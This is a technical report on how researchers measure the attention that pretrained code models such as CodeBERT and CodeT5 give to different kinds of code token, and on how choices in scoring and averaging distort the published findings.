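# Which kinds of code token receive attention in pretrained code models, and what this shows about what the models learn

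## Code tokens, pretrained code models and attention

A pretrained code model is a neural network trained on millions of functions from public repositories. Engineers then adapt it to tasks such as describing a function in English or repairing a bug. Most of these models are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. To compute a new vector for one piece of the input, the network takes a weighted average over the pieces it can read. Anyone who runs the model can record these weights. Researchers sort the pieces of code into types, such as keywords, method names and brackets, measure how much weight each type receives, and try to infer what the model has learned about programs.

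*Explaining Transformer-based Code Models* (Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati, 2022) motivates this kind of analysis with a hypothetical example. A model correctly describes a Python implementation of bubble sort as a bubble sort, but it relies on the indentation, white space or parentheses and ignores what the code computes. A developer who knew this would rightly trust the model less, because it could give the same description to a different algorithm with the same layout.

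The concern about models relying on layout is reasonable, but the bubble sort example is slightly too simple, because indentation is part of Python's grammar. It marks which statements belong to which loop, and nested loops are a reasonable clue to bubble sort. The problem would be a model that used the layout and ignored the comparison and the swap. The argument also assumes that attention weights show which tokens the model relied on, which only experiments that change the input can test.

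### The tokens of one short method

Take this Java method, where `load` stands for a helper method elsewhere in the program:

```java
String readFile(String filename) {
    String content = load(filename);
    return content;
}
```

A compiler first splits the text into tokens according to the grammar of the language, a step called lexing, which gives 19 tokens here. A parser then arranges the tokens into a syntax tree. The top of this tree is a method declaration. The declaration contains the return type, the name, the parameter list and the body. The body contains a variable declaration, whose initial value is a call, and a return statement. The labels that attention studies use depend on the tree. The lexer classes both `readFile` and `load` as identifiers, meaning names that a programmer chose. Only their places in the tree show that the code declares one and calls the other.

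Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues use seven types, taken largely from the output of a parser called tree-sitter. Their scheme labels the example as follows.

| Token type | Tokens in the example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Method name | `readFile` | 1 |
| Input variable | `filename` (twice) | 2 |
| Local variable | `content` (twice) | 2 |
| Method call | `load` | 1 |
| Type identifier | `String` (three times) | 3 |
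| Language keyword | `return` | 1 |
| Other | `(` `)` `{` `=` `(` `)` `;` `;` `}` | 9 |

They admit that the choice of types is subjective, and say that merging input variables with local variables would be just as valid. A coarser scheme would group `String` and `load` with the variables as identifiers. Nearly half of the tokens in this method are punctuation and only one is the method name, so a type can receive a lot of attention simply because it is common, which is why many studies report per-token scores.

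The model takes subwords as input, not these 19 tokens. Its tokenizer learned where to split text from how often character sequences occur, without using the grammar. The name `readFile` may be split into `read` and `File`. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows this split in a longer version of such a method, printed with its attention weights in color.

A subword can also span two token types. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of a call to `.factorial`, which one tokenizer splits into `.factor` and `ial`. The first piece is part punctuation and part name, so no single label fits it. Adding a space after the dot does not change what the program does, but it changes the split to `.` and `factorial` with its leading space. In the paper's example, this change turned the model's translation of the program from wrong to right. Across many such rewrites,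 Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the strongest of the nine models tested, changed its prediction 6.09 percent of the time when the tokenization changed.

### How a layer computes attention

For each position in its input, a transformer layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and gets a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, combine them like this:

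$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the positions, and d_k is the number of entries in one key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. For each query, softmax exponentiates the scaled dot products and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials. The results are the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

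Suppose the layer is updating the `content` in `return content` and, to keep the sums short, can attend to only three tokens: the `content` of the declaration, `load`, and a semicolon. The vectors are invented. The query is (2, 1, 0, 1), so d_k is 4 and the divisor is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `content` | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
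| `load` | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| `;` | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |

The output is the weighted sum of the values, (0.665, 0.489). The semicolon received 9 percent of the attention but contributed nothing, because its value vector is zero. `load` contributed twice as much per unit of weight as `content` did. Real value vectors are rarely exactly zero, but they differ in size, and this alone prevents attention weights from directly measuring influence.

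Without the divisor, the three weights would have been 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, much closer to 1, 0 and 0. Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because dot products grow with the length of the vectors. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k. Large dot products push softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, which slows training.

Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. One head might link a variable to its declaration while another links neighboring tokens. The layer joins the heads' outputs, adds its input back in, and passes the result at each position through a small feed-forward network before the next layer begins.

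In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma, Fard and colleagues (2022) used Java code to train a network with 12 layers of 12 heads. The example method has 19 parser tokens, so it would produce 19 × 19 = 361 weights per head and 51,984 in all, even if the model split no tokens and added no special ones. Any statement that a model "attends to method names" summarizes a table of that size. Above the lowest layer, a weight on `load` applies to a vector that already contains information from neighboring tokens.

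### Who attends to whom

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values come from the same sequence. An encoder, the part of a transformer that reads the input, lets every position attend to every other, so `readFile` can attend to the return statement at the end of the method. A decoder, the part that writes the output one token at a time, masks the tokens after each position, so `load` can attend to the `content` before it but gives zero weight to the `return` after it.

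Encoders of this family put a special token, CLS, in front of the input and use its final vector to represent the whole sequence in classification and ranking. CLS attention is the single row of an encoder's self-attention that holds the weights CLS places on the input. Researchers study how CLS spreads this weight over the code tokens. This differs from the weight that the code tokens place on CLS, though the two are easily confused.

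In encoder-decoder attention, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. When a model generates the word "file" in the summary "Reads a file and returns its content", each head in each decoder layer assigns the tokens of the Java method weights that sum to 1. Each head computes new weights for the next word. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues collect these weights from six decoder layers.

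### Encoders, decoders and three older models

Pretrained code models can have an encoder, a decoder or both. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) argued in *CodeT5* for having both, because they considered encoder-only pretraining poorly suited to generating text and decoder-only pretraining poorly suited to understanding tasks. Later results weaken the claim about decoders. All nine models that Li and colleagues tested are decoder-only, and the largest Qwen2.5-Coder gave correct results on about 76 percent of the Python inputs in a mix of bug fixing, summarization and translation. Most research on attention by token type, however, developed around three earlier and much smaller models.

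All three were pretrained. In pretraining, a model learns from raw data, typically by restoring parts that the engineers have hidden. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on examples of one task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) showed with English text that a pretrained encoder needs only one added output layer to do well on many tasks.

In *CodeBERT*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) apply this method to code. They train an encoder with 125 million parameters on 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, in six programming languages. In one training task, they hide 15 percent of the tokens and the model predicts them. In another, small generators replace some tokens with plausible substitutes, and the model classifies each token as original or replaced.

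GraphCodeBERT adds data flow, a graph of where the value of each variable comes from. In the example method, the parameter `filename` supplies the `filename` in the call, which supplies the declared `content`, which supplies the returned `content`. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) extract this graph from the syntax tree, append its variables to the input as extra positions, and train the model to predict hidden edges. They also restrict attention with a mask. Each extra position may attend to itself, and to another extra position only if the graph has an edge between them in the right direction. Ordinary code tokens still attend to one another freely. Because of the mask, a study that finds GraphCodeBERT's attention following data flow has to separate what the model learned from what the mask imposed.

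CodeT5 has an encoder and a decoder, each with 12 layers according to *CodeT5-RNN* (2026), which still uses the encoder. Salesforce AI Research, where CodeT5's developers worked, says that pretraining teaches the encoder to tag each token as an identifier or not. It also teaches the whole model to recover hidden names, with the same placeholder replacing every occurrence of a name, so both uses of `content` would get the same placeholder. It is therefore unsurprising that the encoder separates names from punctuation, since its developers trained it to do so.

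CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT have no decoder, so using them to generate summaries requires adding one that has not been pretrained. The pretrained encoder supplies the vectors, but the decoder learns which tokens to attend to during fine-tuning. The encoder-decoder attention weights reported by Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues are therefore evidence about the task at least as much as about pretraining.

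### Tasks and metrics

Four tasks recur in this research. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) define them all in *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of benchmarks. In code search, the model finds the piece of code that best matches an English query, such as "read a text file into a string". In code summarization, it writes an English comment for a piece of code. In code refinement, which Lu, Huang and colleagues call code repair, it corrects a buggy function. In code translation, it rewrites a program in another programming language, in their dataset between Java and C#.

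BLEU scores generated text by how many short runs of tokens (usually up to four) it shares with a reference answer. The score can be misleadingly high or low. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues report a BLEU of 91.07 out of 100 for CodeBERT on refinement, although only 5.16 percent of the outputs match the reference exactly. A buggy function and its correction share nearly all their text, so a model that merely copied its input would score high. On summarization, they show that "Parse a dict of headers" scores only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 against a longer reference about parsing cache control headers into a dictionary, though it is not a bad description.

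Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the rank of the correct result, so a correct result in third place contributes one third. MRR depends heavily on the size of the candidate pool. Feng and colleagues ranked each correct function among 999 distractors and report an average MRR of 0.760 for CodeBERT. Guo and colleagues filtered out poor queries, ranked against the whole collection of code, and report 0.693 for CodeBERT and 0.713 for GraphCodeBERT.

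## How attention is turned into a score for each token type

A result such as "method names score 39 out of 100" summarizes the attention weights from thousands of functions in one number. To compute it, researchers decide which attention to record, how to handle names that the tokenizer has split, how to label the code, what to average over and what to divide by. Published studies differ on nearly all of these decisions, and several of these choices can change which token type scores highest.

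### Which attention, and over which text

In an encoder head's table of weights, each row holds the weights that one position gives out, and each column holds the weights that one position receives. A token's score is usually the average of its column, which counts every row equally. In the `readFile` method, nearly half of the rows averaged into an identifier's score belong to brackets, semicolons and similar tokens. Sharma and Fard therefore also plotted the rows of identifiers separately.

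In encoder-decoder attention, which Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues use, each row corresponds to a generated token, so the scores depend on what the model is writing. Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel (2023), in *Where to Look When Repairing Code?*, studied SequenceR, a repair model that rewrites the whole buggy line and gives that line most of its attention. They suggest this may be because the model needs to copy most of the line. For Recoder, a repair model that edits a syntax tree, they recorded only the first self-attention layer because later layers mix information. This makes it easier to assign each weight to a piece of code, but it leaves out what the later layers do.

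Every row also includes weights on special tokens, and these can be large. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that in layers 6 to 10 of the English BERT model, more than half of the attention falls on SEP, a marker that ends each passage of text. If a word type receives 10 percent of all attention in such a layer, dropping SEP and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 raises its share to more than 20 percent. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues write that their seven types cover all tokens and that the scores for each generated token add up to 1. They do not say whether the special tokens count as "other" or are dropped before the rescaling.

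The next step is to parse the code, and the parser must be given the same text as the model. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues cut each input off at 256 tokens. This always keeps the method name, which is near the start, but removes the final return statement and closing brackets of a long method. If the token counts include the removed part, types that tend to occur late appear to receive little attention. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, avoided most of this problem by sampling only snippets shorter than 512 tokens. Researchers must also decide how to handle comments. Sharma and Fard removed them before training their network, whereas Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues kept them and counted them as "other".

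### Sum or mean for split names

The model has separate attention weights for `read` and `File`, but the parser has one label for `readFile`. To get weights for whole words, Clark and colleagues sum the attention to the pieces of a split word and average the attention from them. Each row of the attention matrix still sums to 1.

Saad and Sharma cite this procedure but describe it as averaging a word's subwords. For attention to a word, averaging gives different results from summing. If a row has 0.10 on `read`, 0.06 on `File` and 0.12 on `return`, the sum gives `readFile` 0.16, more than `return`. The mean gives it 0.08, less than `return`, and reduces the row's total from 1 to 0.92.

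The choice between averaging and summing subword attention affects names far more than other tokens. In the Java method that Zhang and colleagues print with its attention weights, the tokenizer breaks `printStackTrace` into three pieces and leaves the keywords whole. Averaging removes two thirds of the attention the three pieces received together. Summing favors split tokens, because if the model spread its attention evenly over subwords, `printStackTrace` would receive three times as much as a keyword. The sum is the better rule because it preserves the total, but then the comparison with even attention has to count subwords rather than whole tokens.

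Sharma and Fard checked whether splitting tokens mattered in their data. They analyzed a random sample of functions with the pieces recombined, then only functions whose tokens the tokenizer had left whole, and got similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, though functions with no split names probably have unusually short and common names. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues do not state their rule for combining scores, but they remark that the scores for each generated token add up to 1, which is consistent with a sum but not a mean.

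*Follow-up Attention* (2022), which compares models with developers, keeps the model's subwords instead of recombining their attention weights. It converts the records of what developers could see to match those subwords, counting a subword as visible if at least one of its characters was. A study of token types using this method would still have to attach the parser's labels to fragments of names.

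Recoder has the reverse problem, because it reads nodes of a syntax tree, and each node may cover many tokens. Huber and colleagues divide a node's attention equally among its tokens. For example, a weight of 15 on the node for `a + b` becomes 5 on each of `a`, `+` and `b`. Parentheses also receive a share, even when the tree the model reads does not contain them, so part of the score for punctuation comes from the conversion.

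### Assigning the types

The three schemes below label the same `readFile` method differently.

| Study | How they label | Types | The example under this scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues | tree-sitter parser | method name, input variable, local variable, method call, type identifier, language keyword, other | 1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 1 and 9 tokens |
| Sharma and Fard | JavaLang parser | identifier, separator, operator, data type, keyword, access modifier | 9, 8, 1, 0, 1 and 0 tokens |
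| Zhang and colleagues | 21 statement categories, guided by the Java specification | method signature, function invocation, variable declaration, if condition, annotation, return, getter, setter, for, while, try, catch, finally, throw, logging, arithmetic, switch, case, break, continue, synchronized | a method signature, a variable declaration (or function invocation) and a return |

In Sharma and Fard's scheme, a high score for identifiers could come from method names, called methods, variables or class names. Their data types include only built-in ones such as `int`, so the example has none, although it contains three type identifiers in the scheme of Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues. The seven types group operators with brackets, constants and comments, so a researcher who suspects that a repair model overlooks a wrong `<` could not use them to test this.

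A label can also cover different tokens in different languages. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues list Python's `True` as a keyword but not Java's `true`, which therefore falls under "other". They also count about 3.9 method calls per Java function but only 1.3 per Python function. This could be because Python programmers call fewer methods, or equally because the labeling rule catches `load(x)` but misses `file.load(x)`.

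Scoring whole statements raises further questions. In the example, `String content = load(filename);` declares a variable and also invokes a function, so its category depends on which rule applies first. The categories are very uneven in size. The four most common ones contain about 61 percent of the 85,030 statements that Zhang and colleagues count, while "synchronized" has 73, so its average is much less certain. To score a statement S, they take a weighted average of the attention a(t) on its tokens:

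$$a(S)=\sum_{t\in S} w(t)\,a(t),\qquad w(t)=\mathrm{softmax}_{t\in S}\,(a(t))$$

w(t) is meant to reduce the contribution of tokens that receive little attention across the corpus, but with the reported numbers it barely does. The highest average weight reported for a Java token is 0.0294 and the lowest is about 0.00005. Softmax exponentiates these values, and the exponentials of such small numbers are all close to 1. In a statement made of just those two tokens, their weights would be 50.7 and 49.3 percent. If the formula works as printed, a statement's score is close to the plain average of its tokens.

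Researchers can also combine the two levels. *Beyond Self-learned Attention* (2024) studies fine-tuned CodeBERT using eight token types from JavaLang, including strings and Booleans, and four statement types from tree-sitter: method signatures, if-else, while and return statements. It takes these elements from earlier research on how expert and novice programmers read code.

### Averaging over heads, layers and functions

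Zhang and colleagues average the attention weights across all heads and layers, whereas Sharma and Fard plot the heads of each layer separately. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues analyze their six decoder layers separately but publish the average, because they found much the same pattern in every layer.

Averaging over heads can hide a specialized head. If one of 12 heads puts 0.90 of its attention on the method name and the others put 0.01 there, the average is about 0.08, the same as if every head put 0.08 there. The average can also make a preference for a position look like a preference for a token type. Clark and colleagues found five heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the next token. In Java, a bracket, dot or semicolon often follows a name, so a head in a code model that always attended to the next token would raise the score of punctuation.

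Averaging over functions creates a less obvious bias. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues add up the attention on a token type over all generated tokens in the test set, then divide by the number of tokens of that type. Longer outputs count for more because each generated token adds another row of attention. Differences in code length have a stronger effect. Suppose two functions have 20 and 200 tokens, each including one method name, and the model generates one token for each function and spreads its attention evenly. The method names receive 1/20 and 1/200, an average of 0.0275. The other 218 tokens share the remaining 1.945, an average of 0.0089. Method names therefore score about three times as high as the other tokens, even though attention is uniform within each function.

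The published scores for method names are inflated because every function has one method name, while most brackets and variables come from long functions, where each token's share of attention is small. The size of this effect depends on how widely function lengths vary, which the published totals do not show.

### Total share and per-token score

A token type's total share is the attention on all its tokens divided by the attention on tokens of every type. Its per-token score is the attention on all its tokens divided by the number of those tokens. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues scale their seven per-token scores to add up to 100. Multiplying a type's scaled score by its number of tokens therefore gives a value proportional to its total share.

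The table does this for CodeBERT on Java summarization. The counts and scores come from Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues. The percentages and the last column were calculated for this report, and they are approximate because the published scores are averages over six layers. The last column is each token type's share of attention divided by its share of tokens, so 1 means the type gets as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly over all tokens.

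| Token type | Tokens | Share of tokens | Published score | Share of attention | Ratio to even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method name | 12,991 | 1.7% | 39.44 | 7.1% | 4.3 |
| Input variable | 44,175 | 5.6% | 13.88 | 8.6% | 1.5 |
| Type identifier | 63,143 | 8.1% | 13.07 | 11.5% | 1.4 |
| Method call | 42,285 | 5.4% | 10.49 | 6.2% | 1.1 |
| Local variable | 101,352 | 12.9% | 10.00 | 14.1% | 1.1 |
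| Other | 446,419 | 56.9% | 7.50 | 46.7% | 0.8 |
| Language keyword | 73,644 | 9.4% | 5.63 | 5.8% | 0.6 |

A single method name receives about five times as much attention as a single token in "other", but "other" takes about 47 percent of the total attention and method names about 7 percent, because "other" contains far more tokens. The per-token score is the better guide to whether the model gives a type disproportionate attention. The total share shows which types make up most of the weighted average, ignoring the sizes of the value vectors.

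Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues defend their choice of token types by arguing that the low score of "other" shows that few tokens outside the six named types contribute. A low per-token score cannot support that claim, because "other" still receives almost half of the attention in total.

A type can receive more than its share of attention and still score below the even-attention level. With seven types and perfectly even attention over a single function, each type would score 100/7, or about 14.3. Input variables score only 13.88, although they receive about 1.5 times as much attention as their share of the tokens would give them. Their score is low because the high rate of method names raises the total by which all the scores are divided. Splitting a type also raises this total. If the researchers had divided "other" into brackets and everything else, both at a rate of 7.50, the method-name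 score would have dropped from 39.4 to about 36.7 without any change in the model, while the ratio of method-name attention to even attention would have stayed at 4.3.

That 4.3 for method names is probably too high, for two reasons. The difference between short and long functions raises it. It would also be raised if the researchers added up attention over subwords but counted parser tokens, and the counts suggest that they did. The test set has 10,955 Java functions and 12,991 method-name tokens, about 1.2 per function. Counting subwords would probably have given a higher number, since Java programmers often build method names from several words.

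It is not always clear which measure a study reports. Sharma and Fard divide the attention on each special token by its number of occurrences and say that they plotted the other types in a similar way. But identifiers reach 30 to 45 percent in their plot. In a method like `readFile`, which has nine identifiers, per-token weights of 0.30 would add up to 2.7, and the weights in a row of attention can only add up to 1. The plotted values make sense as each type's total share of attention. If so, their comparison of identifiers with CLS compares a large group of tokens with a single token. They acknowledge that identifiers and separators may score high because they are the most frequent tokens.

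### Grouping types together

Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues also add up the scores within two larger groups. "Naming" consists of method names, input variables and local variables, and "structure" consists of method calls, type identifiers and keywords. For Java summarization, naming scores 63 percent, structure 29 percent and other tokens 7.5 percent.

Each score is a rate per token, so adding the scores does not give a rate for the whole group. It also gives 12,991 method names as much weight as 101,352 local variables. Pooling the tokens avoids this by dividing the total attention on a group by its total number of tokens, then rescaling the result. The pooled figures below are again approximate, calculated from the published counts and scores for CodeBERT.

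| Task | Published: naming, structure, other | Pooled: naming, structure, other |
|---|---|---|
| Java summarization | 63, 29, 7.5 | 44, 31, 25 |
| Code refinement | 56, 38, 6 | 50, 34, 16 |
| Translation, Java to C# | 42, 51, 6 | 35, 46, 18 |

Pooling doesn't change the order within each task. Naming still leads in summarization and structure still leads in translation, but the size of the leads changes a lot. In summarization, naming's lead over structure shrinks from 34 points to 13. Pooling changes the comparison between tasks more. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues expected refinement to fall between the other two tasks, and with their sums it does, but after pooling it has the highest naming score of the three.

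The finding that translation relies on structure also depends on counting the names of called methods as structure. A researcher could reasonably count them as naming instead, because programmers choose method names such as `load`. Moving method calls from structure to naming changes the published scores from 42 for naming and 51 for structure to 67 for naming and 27 for structure. With pooled tokens, the scores change from 35 for naming and 46 for structure to about 43 for naming and 38 for structure.

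### Comparing languages

The Python data contain no tokens labelled as type identifiers, so six types share the 100 points in Python, compared with seven in Java. This alone raises every Python score. It explains almost all of the difference between CodeBERT's method-name scores, 39.4 for Java and 46.2 for Python, so that difference is weak evidence that the model relies more on the name in Python. (The paper's discussion swaps the two languages, but its table and its remark about the missing type both support this order.) If type identifiers are left out for Java and the other six scores are rescaled to total 100, the Java method-name score becomes 100 × 39.44/86.93, or about 45.4.

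For GraphCodeBERT, the same correction raises the Java score from 41.0 to about 47.2, compared with 54.2 for Python. About half of the original gap remains, so some of the difference between the languages may be real for this model. Such comparisons can change with the scoring method. CodeBERT's published score for the naming group is higher for Python (68) than for Java (63), but pooling the tokens gives about 41 for Python and 44 for Java.

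### What a comparable study should report

Other researchers can redo these calculations, and merge or split types without running the model again, if a study publishes the number of parser tokens, the number of subwords and the total attention before any rescaling for each type in each layer. The study also has to state which positions' attention rows it used, how it handled special tokens and comments, and whether it summed or averaged over subwords. A short example function with every token labelled would answer most questions about the labelling scheme.

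Scores also need a baseline of evenly spread attention. Clark and colleagues give one for SEP, which occurs twice in a passage of 128 tokens. Even attention would give it about 1/64 of the total, so more than half is clearly exceptional. Huber and colleagues apply the idea to token types with "distance from uniformity", a measure in which 1 means as much attention as an even spread would give. Pradel (2023), in *Thinking Like a Developer?*, slides on the same line of research, puts even attention at 0 and no attention at −1. A value of 0.5 means half the even amount on the first scale but one and a half times it on the second, so readers need to know which scale a study uses.

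Researchers should calculate this baseline within each function and then average the results, giving each function the same weight as in the attention score. In the functions of 20 and 200 tokens, attention spread evenly would give method names 5 percent and 0.5 percent, an average of 2.75 percent. Method names received that same average share, so their ratio is 1 and the false preference disappears. If the attention scores sum over subwords, the baseline must also count subwords.

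For a decoder, the baseline has to account for the mask, which lets early tokens receive attention from more positions than later tokens. If each of the 19 tokens in `readFile` attended evenly to itself and everything before it, the method name, which is the second token, would receive about 13 percent of all attention, and the closing brace, which is the last, would receive about 0.3 percent.

Comparing attention with an even spread does not account for patterns that come from the architecture rather than from training, so an untrained copy of the network would be a useful second control. Clark and colleagues used a similar control when they tested how well BERT's attention could predict the grammar of English sentences. They kept the pretrained word and position vectors, randomized the remaining weights, and compared the results with those of the trained model.

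## Attention inside pretrained encoders

Two 2022 studies measured how pretrained encoders distribute self-attention over code before fine-tuning, and their results on keywords seem to conflict. Sharma and Fard found that keywords and access modifiers get very little attention, but Zhang and colleagues found that the modifiers `public` and `private` rank near the top.

### A BERT trained only on Java

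Sharma and Fard wanted to compare code with English, so they copied the setup of Clark and colleagues as closely as they could. They trained the same BERT architecture from scratch on 164,923 Java functions. BERT learns to restore hidden tokens and to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text. On held-out functions, the Java model restored 87.44 percent of the hidden tokens and classified 94.75 percent of the pairs correctly.

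They then recorded its attention on functions from the test set. In layers 1 to 11, identifiers received 30 to 45 percent of the attention. Separators (brackets, commas and semicolons) came second and overtook identifiers in layer 12. Operators, keywords, modifiers and data types followed far behind, in that order.

Sharma and Fard conclude that BERT treats identifiers and separators as important. Their percentages appear to be total shares of attention, so they should be compared with how common these tokens are. In the counts that Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues published, evidently for the same test set, the five types that consist of names make up 34 percent of the tokens. The share is probably higher in Sharma and Fard's data, which excludes comments. Attention spread evenly over the tokens would therefore also give identifiers between 30 and 45 percent, so the plot shows no clear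 preference for them.

The special tokens CLS and SEP each received between 0 and 0.10 of the attention in the Java model, compared with up to 0.6 in English. Part of the gap arises because Sharma and Fard divide by the number of occurrences, while Clark and colleagues add up the attention on both SEP tokens in a passage. But halving the English figure to adjust for this still leaves 0.3, three times the Java maximum.

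Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to SEP when their function doesn't apply, which may explain why SEP gets so much more attention in English text. Each row of attention weights must add up to 1, so a head whose function doesn't apply still has to put its attention somewhere. In one English head, for example, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, and most words that aren't nouns attend to SEP. Clark and colleagues also calculated that from layer 5 upward, where attention to SEP becomes high, a small change in that attention would barely affect the model's training loss.

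Much of the attention on Java's separators may also come from idle heads, in which case it is weak evidence of the separators' importance. Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT attends to SEP and CLS because they are always present, and to periods and commas because they are so frequent. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, also reports this explanation. Brackets and semicolons are at least as frequent in Java as periods and commas are in English. The attention also appears at a similar depth, since heads in the deep layers of English BERT attend to periods and commas, and separators receive the most attention in the last layer of the Java model. Repeating the gradient calculation on the Java model would show whether idle heads are the cause.

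Attention also depends on position. The Java model puts about 30 percent of its attention on each token's immediate neighbors, which in Java are often separators.

Sharma and Fard also plotted the attention from identifiers to other tokens. Up to layer 11, most of it goes to other identifiers, less to separators and operators, and least to data types, modifiers and keywords. They infer that BERT fails to connect a variable with its type, but I doubt the plot can show this.

 

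Only built-in types count as data types here, so attention from `content` to `String` would raise the score for identifiers. Even with a built-in type, as in `int count`, strong attention from `count` to one `int` would look small beside the combined attention to twenty other names.

### Filling in hidden tokens

Sharma and Fard next tested whether the model could predict which type of token belongs in each position. They hid all the tokens of one type in a function, for example every keyword, and had the model predict them. A prediction counted as correct if it had the right type, even if it was the wrong token.

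| Hidden type | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attention received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | low |
| Separator | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | high |
| Operator | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | low |
| Identifier | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 | high |
| Keyword | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.79 | low |
| Data type | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.78 | low |
| Decimal integer | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 | not plotted |

For each type, precision is the fraction of the model's predictions of that type that are correct, recall is the fraction of gaps of that type that the model fills correctly, and F1 combines the two.

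The paper relates the lower scores for keywords, data types and integers to the low attention that these tokens receive. But modifiers and operators also receive little attention, and they score 0.99 and 0.96. Sharma and Fard explain that modifiers are easy to guess because Java has fewer than five of them, which is sensible but has nothing to do with attention. It is also hard to see how the proposed link would work, because the model predicts a missing token using attention from that token's position to the surrounding code, while the attention that a keyword receives is used to update other tokens.

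The model fills 95 percent of keyword gaps with a keyword, but only 68 percent of its keyword predictions are right, presumably because it also puts keywords in gaps where another type belongs. The rarity of keywords may be enough to explain this low precision. Suppose code has ten identifiers for each keyword, about the ratio in `readFile`. If the model wrongly put a keyword in 4 or 5 of every 100 identifier gaps, those errors alone would lower keyword precision to about 68 percent.

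### Identifiers in place of CLS

Because the other tokens attend little to CLS, Sharma and Fard reasoned that its vector must be a poor summary of the function, and proposed that the vectors of the identifiers might do better.

The reasoning conflates the attention that CLS receives with the attention it gives. A layer builds the CLS vector using the attention that CLS gives to other tokens, while the attention it receives only determines how much it contributes to their vectors. The Java model also used the CLS vector to judge 94.75 percent of the passage pairs correctly, so the vector can't be empty. Still, identifiers might make a better summary, and the experiment tests this directly.

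The task was clone detection, in which a classifier decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The data came from BigCloneBench, a collection of Java code pairs that Lu and colleagues describe as covering 10 functionalities, with 901,028 pairs for training and 415,416 for testing. Sharma and Fard froze the pretrained BERT encoder and trained only a linear layer on top, called the head. The scores therefore show what a simple classifier can extract from the existing vectors. Ordinary fine-tuning would also update the encoder, which could then learn to collect the relevant information in CLS.

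The new representation is the sum of the vectors of all the identifiers in a function, each weighted by its attention. It improved the F1 score at every layer. The CLS scores in the next table are calculated from the identifier scores and the published percentage gains.

| Layer of the Java BERT | F1 with CLS | F1 with identifiers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.848 | 605% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.860 | 185% |
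| 4 | 0.62 | 0.867 | 40% |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.872 | 10% |
| Pooled output | 0.84 | 0.875 | 4% |

The paper's abstract highlights the gain of 605 percent, which reflects the weakness of the baseline more than the value of identifiers. The published percentages imply that CLS at layer 1 had a precision of 0.068, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.12. A classifier that called every pair a clone would get these scores if 13.7 percent of the pairs were clones and the scores were macro averages, which are averages over the clone and non-clone classes. For clones, precision would be 0.137, recall 1 and F1 0.24. For non-clones, all three would be 0.

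Such a collapse is plausible. *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT* (2022) found that the versions of BigCloneBench were highly imbalanced between clones and non-clones, while *MAGNET* (2025), which uses a similarly filtered version, describes a training set with equal numbers of each. A head that learned nothing useful from balanced data could easily give every pair the same answer. If it had called every pair a non-clone, it would have scored 0.46, and the gain from identifiers would have been 83 percent, even though neither vector's contents had changed.

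The CodeBERT experiment is a fairer comparison. Using identifiers raised CodeBERT's F1 from 0.63 to 0.76, and that of a variant trained only to restore hidden tokens from 0.63 to 0.79. CodeBERT gains more than the pooled output of the Java BERT, perhaps because it wasn't pretrained to judge pairs of passages, a task that would push CLS to summarize the whole input.

The two CodeBERT variants should not be compared, because their scores seem to follow different formulas. CodeBERT with CLS has an F1 of 0.629, which is below both its precision of 0.634 and its recall of 0.763. F1 for a single class can't be lower than both, but macro-averaged F1 can. The other variant's scores fit the single-class formula to four decimal places. Semeru's *Code Code CloneDetection BigCloneBench*, which reproduces the benchmark's documentation, reports that the evaluation script switched from macro to single-class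 F1 in September 2021, so the two variants may have been scored with different versions of the script.

The layer-1 result suggests that the gain comes from shared names, a simpler explanation than attention picking out the useful tokens. After a single layer, an identifier's vector is still close to the vector of its name, so the sum is roughly a list of the names in the function. That sum already reaches 0.848, and the rest of the network adds less than 0.03. Functions that copy a file probably call many of the same library methods, and with only 10 functionalities in the data, shared names help a lot in matching functions that do the same thing.

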